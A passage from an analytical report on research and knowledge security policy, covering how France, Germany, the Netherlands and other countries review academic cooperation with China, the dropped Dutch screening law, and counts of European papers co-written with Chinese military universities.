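Each instrument has gaps. Funding conditions apply only to those who accept the funding, and d'Hooghe and Lammertink note that 75 per cent of American research is privately funded. Visa screening does not cover collaboration by video call, and reviews of agreements miss papers that professors write together without a formal agreement. These gaps are a good argument for using several instruments, but combining them can create problems. Universities in the United States faced what the study calls a "noodle bowl" of regulations, which changed quickly and were not always consistent.

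According to the 2022 comparison, no country had yet published a national list of safe or unsafe areas for cooperation. Taiwan seems to be at least a partial exception, since its manual names six fields that need special protection. One of them, agricultural science and technology, is very broad.

### Who decides: France and Germany

Suppose a laboratory wants to start a joint project on new materials with a Chinese university. In France, the agreement would go through these steps:

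1. The university negotiates the agreement. By law it is free to work with foreign institutions, but under government supervision.
2. A defence official at the university sends the text to the senior defence and security official at the Ministry of Higher Education and Research.
3. The higher education and foreign ministries have one month to object. If they do not, the agreement counts as approved.
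4. If the laboratory lies in a "restricted regime zone", access to its rooms and computer systems is subject to control as well. Research institutions and ministries draw these zones together, using checklists, and breaking the rules can lead to criminal penalties.

The ministries start from the text of the agreement, but d'Hooghe and Lammertink could not find out what else they consult or how thorough they are. A French Senate report counted 912 files between January 2019 and mid-2021, with a negative review in 6.5 per cent of cases, or about 59. D'Hooghe and Lammertink think this suggests "a certain level of effectiveness". It shows that the government sometimes says no, but not that those 59 projects were dangerous or that the other 850 or so were safe. The total also looks low for a rule that covers every international agreement. Even if France's 72 universities had submitted all the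 files, each would have submitted only about five a year.

In Germany the university would decide, and the approach in the study involves no outside approval. The federal government has no authority over higher education, which is the responsibility of the 16 states. A researcher could work through the rectors' 59 questions on China, or use the six criteria of the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), which include the security situation, the rule of law and the quality of the partner institution. Federal ministries offer webinars and information. The university then weighs what its staff have found out about the partner, but nobody checks whether they asked the questions. One interviewee thought the necessary rules had existed for years and only needed more attention. Others doubted that the guidance did much to make individual researchers comply.

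The study lists both approaches among its best practices, but the French one leaves the judgement to ministries and the German one leaves it to researchers. A French ministry can use intelligence that a university will never see, and it has no stake in the project's funding. A refusal from the government may also do less damage to the relationship with the Chinese partner. The French approach also addresses the competition problem raised in the 2020 report, because a rival French university would have to submit the same project to the same ministries. German researchers understand the science better and can adjust a project instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The French arrangement seems stronger for the small number of projects in sensitive fields, but it creates a lot of paperwork for the rest.

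D'Hooghe and Lammertink also praise the French zones for restricting laboratory access rather than visas, which avoids profiling people by country. This is only partly convincing, because whoever decides who may enter could still profile people in the same way.

### Military use and the costs of protection

The study has no separate chapter on military use, but it records a change in Australia's approach. Officials and universities there had tried to judge whether a piece of research was dual-use, which is very difficult. They shifted their attention to relationships, such as a partner institute's ties to a foreign army, which a university can at least investigate. However, an Australian interviewee complained that universities had to rely on open sources, and wanted more information from the government.

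Taiwan goes furthest by banning cooperation with Chinese military agencies outright. In 2022 it was investigating two professors on suspicion of leaking state secrets. They had taught anti-ship missile and semiconductor technology in China under a Chinese talent programme. D'Hooghe and Lammertink describe these enforcement cases but do not count military partnerships in any of the nine countries.

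The evidence that protective measures cause harm also consists of examples. The clearest is the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice ran from 2018 to February 2022 to protect American technology from Chinese espionage. Critics said it was ineffective and unfair to Chinese Americans and Chinese residents. AWTI adds that American authorities wrongly prosecuted some researchers over alleged links with China, which contributed to researchers leaving the country.

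Some Australians called the duty to report foreign agreements a "bureaucratic nightmare". A British interviewee expected that some projects would never start because the paperwork for a planned register of foreign influence would cost too much. Another feared a new McCarthyism in universities.

Many interviewees worried about "securitization", which Shih, Chubb and Cooney-O'Donoghue define as the process by which people come to see real or perceived threats as justifying extraordinary measures. Germany tries to avoid it by treating the risks as part of research ethics and often leaving out the word "security". That may keep researchers supportive, but d'Hooghe and Lammertink warn that it may not make clear to them that the risks are new.

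### From China to every country

Unlike the centre's earlier reports, which were about China, this one covers knowledge security in general, and most of the policies in it are country-neutral. Finland was the only one of the nine with a recent document specifically on China. Even that document mentions China only in its background text, and its recommendations could apply to any country.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strengthened the case for the wider scope, because it showed that a university could suddenly need rules for a different country. But the study gives less detail about China than the 2020 report, which had a chapter on the country. It explains how Australia organizes a taskforce, but not how to recognize a Chinese institute that works for the PLA. Japan's experience suggests that this detail matters, because researchers there had neutral checklists but little insight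 into the risks of particular Chinese institutions.

### Evidence that the measures work

None of the nine countries had carried out an official, comprehensive evaluation. AWTI likewise found that nobody had formally evaluated any of the 120 measures on the OECD's research security portal. d'Hooghe and Lammertink therefore relied on interviewees' opinions, attendance at events and university websites, and they call their conclusions cautious. Awareness seemed to have risen in Australia, Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. People liked the bodies that bring universities and governments together. Clear, detailed and consistent rules seemed easier to follow.

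All of this is plausible, but none of it measures whether less knowledge reached people who should not have it. American policy on Confucius Institutes shows that visible results can overstate a policy's effect. After Congress threatened universities' funding, 104 of the 118 institutes had closed or were closing by June 2022. But a report by the National Association of Scholars, which d'Hooghe and Lammertink cite, found that universities had replaced a considerable number of them with similar programmes.

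Unwanted transfer is much harder to count than institutes. Testing whether a measure reduced it would require figures from before and after, for instance on joint projects with military-linked universities in sensitive fields, and preferably figures from a similar country that had not adopted the measure. A comparison of policies like this one can show what governments have tried and what the people involved think of it, but not whether any measure reduced unwanted transfer.

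### The council's advice to the government

The study does not assess Dutch policy. It offers the Netherlands lessons from other countries, above all from bodies in which universities and security services talk to each other, and from government support for measures that universities develop themselves. AWTI covered Dutch policy in its own report. By November 2022 the Netherlands had national guidelines, an advice desk for researchers and compulsory risk analyses at universities and research institutes, and the government was planning to screen individuals in sensitive fields. The council considered the country fairly advanced but found that many researchers and administrators still lacked awareness and skills. AWTI's *Policy responses strengthening knowledge security* (2023), a later comparison with Austria, examines Dutch policy directly and names the 2022 study as an inspiration.

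The council built the study's main lessons into its recommendations, calling for coherent and practical measures, good coordination, and support for initiatives from universities. It was less careful with the evidence, writing that the study "shows a correlation" between the effectiveness of a policy and qualities such as coherence. The study covered only nine countries and did not measure effectiveness, so it could not show a correlation. The council also gives the number of countries as twelve.

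AWTI criticized fixed lists of forbidden fields and countries more strongly than the study did. It argued that, depending on its length, a list either blocks too much harmless work or protects too little. Lists also lag behind science, and a clever applicant can describe a risky project so that it falls outside them. These objections are strong against a list that decides cases on its own but weaker against one that only triggers a closer look, and AWTI accepts that lists can be useful as one source of information. The objections don't apply to the French review, which looks at agreements one by one, but AWTI did not recommend that either.

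Instead it proposed a "maturity model", borrowed from cyber security, which sets out increasingly demanding levels of protection in areas such as unwanted transfer, self-censorship and financial dependence. A research group aims for the level that fits its own risks, which need not be the highest. A history department might need strong protection against self-censorship and hardly any against technology theft, while a semiconductor laboratory might need the reverse. The model is more concrete than the 2020 report's call for proportionality, but the council left open how to decide which level a group needs.

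It also wanted larger security teams inside universities, with direct access to the board and perhaps the power to give binding advice. Some sensitive research could move to institutes better equipped to protect it, as happens with classified work in the United States. Such protection can exclude foreign staff. At the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, for example, employees who work on defence contracts need a security clearance, and according to the council foreigners almost never qualify for one.

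## Policy and new evidence up to 2026

In April 2019 the television programme *Nieuwsuur* suggested that Dutch ministers were contradicting one another about Chinese PhD researchers. Van Engelshoven (2019), the education minister, denied this in a short letter to parliament. She wrote that she and the foreign minister both wanted to continue working with China, with a good balance between opportunities and risks. The letter gave universities little help in assessing particular partners. By late 2026 the Netherlands had national guidelines, an advice desk and security teams at its universities, but still no law on screening researchers.

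The first package of measures came in November 2020, a month after the centre's report on sustainable cooperation. The Dutch government's *Knowledge security in higher education and research* (2020) set out plans to raise awareness, have institutions define their security policies more clearly, and develop screening for fields that pose a higher risk to national security. Three weeks later Van Engelshoven gave parliament more detail on the guidelines and advice desk she planned. The measures were to be country-neutral, although her letter was about China.

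### The 2020 survey of partnerships

With that letter, Van Engelshoven sent parliament a survey of what Dutch universities had agreed with China. For the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Verkenning wetenschappelijke samenwerking Nederlandse en Chinese kennisinstellingen* (2020), the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) approached the universities of Delft, Eindhoven, Twente, Wageningen, Rotterdam and Groningen. The universities provided 183 memoranda of understanding, which outline a partnership without binding anyone to it.

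RVO found that just over 30 of the 183 memoranda had a link to Made in China 2025 and might weaken the Netherlands' position in innovation. About half of those concerned information technology. RVO also looked for partners listed in the Australian tracker of Chinese defence universities, and judged about 10 of the memoranda with such partners to be risky. It did not count joint laboratories or company partnerships that had no memorandum, and more than half of the country's universities were not in the survey.

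RVO also found that professors and researchers usually started the agreements, and that the checks before signing were mainly legal and took place below the university board. A university could easily have a sensitive partnership without its board knowing. No one kept a national register of PhD researchers. Four of the universities reported a total of just over 800 Chinese PhD researchers, and the other two supplied no figures. Researchers on Chinese scholarships were especially hard to count because they had no employment contract with the university.

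RVO wanted an independent committee of experts to examine existing partnerships. Van Engelshoven promised to consider this and asked universities to recheck their own agreements.

### Guidelines and an advice desk

The government and the universities published the *National knowledge security guidelines* in January 2022, after they had been due in the spring of 2021. The chapter on academic values comes before the one on threats. The Dutch version, *Nationale leidraad kennisveiligheid*, warns against measures that lead to arbitrary exclusion, suspicion or discrimination. It also recommends that each institution have an ethics committee that can advise on the ethical use of research results.

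The advice desk takes institutions' questions about international cooperation. Several ministries and the intelligence services pool what they know and give the institution a single, non-binding answer. According to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2026), the desk gave more than 640 opinions nationwide in four years. Dialogic's *Evaluation Knowledge Security Desk* (2026) concluded that the desk had done a lot to raise awareness but was becoming less useful to experienced institutions, which found its advice rather generic. Rianne Letschert, the education minister in 2026, plans to add a centre of expertise on sanctions, export law and sensitive technology. The desk will also start warning institutions without being asked.

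Letschert also had the institutions' progress measured. In 2023 and 2024 they were still writing policies, and by 2026 they were carrying them out and evaluating them. Most now had fixed procedures for assessing risks and central lists of their international partnerships, which would have made RVO's work in 2020 much easier. Nobody has measured whether these procedural improvements reduce knowledge leaks.

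Several of these measures resemble the centre's advice:

| Advice from the centre | Closest later measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A support desk for questions about Chinese institutions (2019) | Advice desk | Covers every country |
| Tell everyone which criteria apply to partners (2020) | Uniform risk indicators, drawn up by the ministry and the institutions | Followed a motion in parliament |
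| Match measures to the risk (2020) | Knowledge security profiles, in preparation since 2026 | Classify whole institutions, not projects |
| A "green list" of safe research areas (2020) | Planned list of sensitive technologies | Names risky areas, not safe ones |
| Closer cooperation between EU countries (2020) | EU recommendation on research security (2024) | Not binding |

Similarity between the centre's recommendations and Dutch policy is weak evidence of influence, because other countries and advisers were proposing much the same things. Fewer documents mention the centre. In December 2020 the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2020) named it among the bodies that raise awareness through seminars and reports. But the studies Van Engelshoven said she had used to design the measures were the RVO survey and Clingendael's work on Chinese influence. The clearest link is the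 2022 comparison, which AWTI commissioned and used for its advice to the government. Dutch officials had discussed the 2020 recommendations with d'Hooghe and Lammertink before publication, so some of the ideas may have come from the government.

### The screening law

The screening plan raised the same question as the 2018 report, namely whom a country may keep out of which research. In 2022 then education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf announced screening for researchers and master's students in sensitive fields. The government at first planned to screen only people from outside Europe, before their residence procedure. It dropped that restriction because of advice from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the state's own lawyers. In January 2025 the Dutch government (2025) told parliament that it could not use nationality to decide whom to screen.

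The bill that went out for public consultation in April 2025 therefore covered everyone entering a sensitive field, which was fairer but meant screening many more people. Pascoe (2026), in *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped*, puts the number at 8,000 a year. *Further delay in screening scientists in sensitive fields*, in Delft's university paper Delta, reported that about 40 per cent of researchers taking jobs in science and engineering would have had to be screened, in addition to master's students.

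On 11 June 2026 Letschert dropped the plan. Her reasons, in the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), are worth going through because most of them would apply to any such law:

- Nobody had found a way to mark out exactly where screening was necessary. Deciding whether a technology is sensitive takes people who know both the latest science and the security risks. Such people are scarce and work for many different organisations.
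- Universities were to designate their own sensitive research groups, but they would have had to publish these decisions. Anyone hoping to steal the knowledge would then have known where to look.
- Screening achieves little if a university and a company share a sensitive technology and only the university's staff go through it.
- The education inspectorate could not tell from the draft whether it would be able to supervise the law. It wanted to know, for example, what counted as "access".
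- Long waits could send good applicants to other countries.

The governing parties had agreed to screen only researchers and PhD students from outside the EU, but Letschert told parliament that this would not hold up legally. The main remaining way to make the scheme smaller is therefore to shorten the list of fields it covers.

At the end of October, in the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), Letschert reported on her study of a "narrow" screening law. According to Vox's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026), she is considering leaving out master's students and shortening the list of sensitive technologies, but cannot yet say which fields would remain. She is also looking at an alternative that would require institutions to run their own access policy. She hopes to tell parliament in spring 2027 whether a narrow law is feasible. Letschert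 also wants universities and companies to face similar rules, but the cabinet has already decided against knowledge security screening in the private sector, as Delta notes. That decision makes even a narrow law for universities harder to justify.

In 2025 the broadcaster NOS found that universities had already turned down hundreds of partnerships and job applications on the advice of their own security teams. Some institutions told the ministry that this limits academic freedom, while a growing number see knowledge security as a protection against covert influence. The abandoned bill would have given legal protection to the people it covered, whereas an applicant rejected by a university may never learn the reason or be able to challenge it.

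Other rules apply to specific countries. Since 2019 a government task force has helped institutions comply with EU sanctions on passing certain knowledge to North Korea, Iran, Belarus and Russia. China is not among them, so universities depend mainly on the country-neutral measures when working with Chinese partners. Since May 2025, leaking sensitive information that is not a state secret can also be a crime if it could seriously harm Dutch interests.

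Letschert has set aside 80 million euros up to 2031 for digital and physical protection, on top of an earlier 17.6 million. The universities' association says protection is expensive and universities do not all face the same risk. It also wants more clarity about dual-use research, such as work on drones. Universities still seem to find this issue the hardest after six years of policy.

### European rules

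The Council of the EU adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in May 2024. Letschert also supports a European centre of expertise, a shared platform for checking partners, and security measures in the research programme for 2028 to 2034. A leak through a German or Belgian partner would undo much of the protection a Dutch university puts in place by itself. In its *Research Security Monitor* of February 2026, the European Commission presented some Dutch measures as good practice.

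The EU can be stricter about research it funds, because restricting who may receive a grant is legally much easier than restricting who may enter a laboratory. The Horizon Europe work programme for 2023 and 2024 excluded organisations established in China from "innovation actions", the projects closest to the market. Dutch policy, by contrast, avoids naming countries.

### Papers written with the Chinese military

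In May 2022, a group of European newsrooms led by Follow the Money in the Netherlands and CORRECTIV in Germany published a count of research with Chinese military partners, which the centre's reports had not included. The newsrooms went through about 350,000 scientific publications and found 2,994 studies since 2000 in which European universities had worked with Chinese military universities, according to NL Times' *European universities partnered with Chinese military on 3,000 studies in two decades*. Of these, 2,210 involved the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers directly to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. The Netherlands took part in 288 of the studies, behind Britain with 1,389 and Germany with 349.

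DW, one of the participating newsrooms, reported in *Are European academics helping China's military?* (2022) that the Netherlands had more papers with NUDT than Germany, which had at least 230. The two rankings are compatible if NL Times counted papers with all military institutions and DW counted only those with NUDT. In that case, more than 230 of the 288 Dutch studies must have been with NUDT, a large number for a country with far fewer researchers than Germany.

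Unlike most other measures, counting NUDT papers does not require judging how close an institution's ties to the military are, because NUDT is part of the armed forces. A joint paper is also good evidence that its authors, or at least their groups, worked together, although this is less certain when the author list is very long.

It is much weaker evidence of harm. Several papers may come from one project, as DW points out, and anyone can read a published paper, including Chinese officers who never met its authors. DW asked independent researchers about a few of the German papers. One was on tracking groups of people, and an expert thought its use against Uyghurs was hard to miss. For another, on estimating the depth of objects in images, the balance of risks and benefits was unclear. Nobody had traced any of this work into a weapon. Some of the German universities replied that their work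 was basic research, which needs no export licence.

The count of joint papers can also be too low, because the most valuable knowledge transfer may never be published. DW describes a Chinese NUDT graduate who did a PhD in Germany, then returned to work at NUDT and could no longer talk about his research. His supervisor had never thought much about the military connection. Delta revealed that dozens of Chinese military personnel had earned doctorates in Delft. A list of joint papers would not show what these researchers learned about running a laboratory or solving a hard problem.

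The joint papers covered fields including artificial intelligence, robotics and quantum research, but DW gives no separate number for AI. The distinction between basic and applied research helps little in AI. Alex Joske, whose work the centre had relied on in 2020, told DW that a researcher might develop algorithms for coordinating groups of objects one year and see them applied to drone swarms the next.

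### The CEIAS assessment

In 2025 the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank founded in Slovakia, published a broader count of Dutch ties with China. The count, Hofstede's *The Netherlands*, draws on public sources and on documents that Follow the Money had obtained through freedom of information requests. Hofstede found almost 500 ties, of which roughly 200 (40 per cent) involved universities linked to the PLA. Half of those, roughly 100, were "high" or "very high" risk, compared with RVO's 10 risky memoranda.

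The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the danger grew tenfold. RVO looked only at memoranda from six universities, and its staff considered the individual agreements. CEIAS included many kinds of ties, some of which had ended, and took its approximate risk levels from the Australian tracker, which rates Chinese institutions rather than individual agreements. A project on tomatoes could therefore be classed as high-risk because of another department's work. Agriculture was the most common priority area in the Dutch data, and Hofstede found limited sharing in other sensitive areas. CEIAS also lists the US State Department and the government of Taiwan among its donors.

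Delft has or had ties with four of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with especially close links to the arms industry. Huawei works with seven Dutch universities, but the topics of its research with Delft are blacked out in the documents, so outsiders cannot tell how sensitive they are. In Eindhoven, researchers with a Chinese military connection studied armoured concrete. The Dutch defence ministry provided the NATO bullets for the work, so it too had evidently failed to check the researchers' backgrounds.

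Hofstede nevertheless considers the Netherlands a success by European standards, partly because journalists and parliament have made so much public. He doubts that the voluntary approach can go much further, since many academics already dislike the existing measures. He expected a screening law to cover what voluntary measures could not, but that law has now failed.

He also revisits the question of reciprocity. Chinese students and researchers came to the Netherlands in large numbers, while little expertise flowed back. As China gets ahead in more fields, its universities may no longer need Dutch partners. In 2020 Philips China ended a joint programme with Eindhoven and Zhejiang University because it preferred to work with Zhejiang alone.

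### Researchers on Chinese scholarships

A Clingendael institute study, which shares an author with the centre's reports, filled part of the gap that RVO had found in the figures on PhD researchers. Clingendael counted about 2,197 CSC-funded PhD researchers in the Netherlands in 2023, close to half of them in strategic fields. Dutch universities depended on them only to a limited extent. The 2,197 figure is not comparable with RVO's 800, which covered all Chinese PhD researchers but only at four universities.

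"Strategic" is also a wide category, and most people in it presumably have nothing to do with the army. Still, universities acted on the study. According to Hofstede, most of their agreements with the CSC are now cancelled or under review. A university as a whole depends little on the CSC and can manage without it, but an individual research group may lose half its PhD researchers. Ending an agreement also does not remove the risk, since the same person can apply with other funding.

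### How strict to be

Danny Pronk, a defence expert at Clingendael, responded to the journalists' count by saying that the Netherlands must be much stricter about the fields in which it works with Chinese scientists. He feared that vital knowledge had already leaked. Joris Teer, an analyst at HCSS, also favours a stricter approach. Others quoted by DW wanted background checks on Chinese researchers like those on Iranians. Dutch lawyers have since ruled out a similar measure.

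In a 2025 report, the China Knowledge Network defended cooperation and argued that measures should differ by discipline. The foreign ministry set up the network after its 2019 policy paper on China, and the Leiden Asia Centre helps manage it. The 2025 report therefore partly continues the centre's position and is not independent support for the 2020 advice.

The network has the better argument on disciplines, since Dutch research with China ranges from horticulture to aerospace. But considering the discipline is not enough when the partner is NUDT, a military university with little reason to work on anything the army cannot use. A Dutch university would lose little by refusing all joint work with it. The subject matters much more for civilian universities with some military ties, but someone still has to judge it project by project. The experts who could do this are the same scarce people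 Letschert could not find for her screening law.
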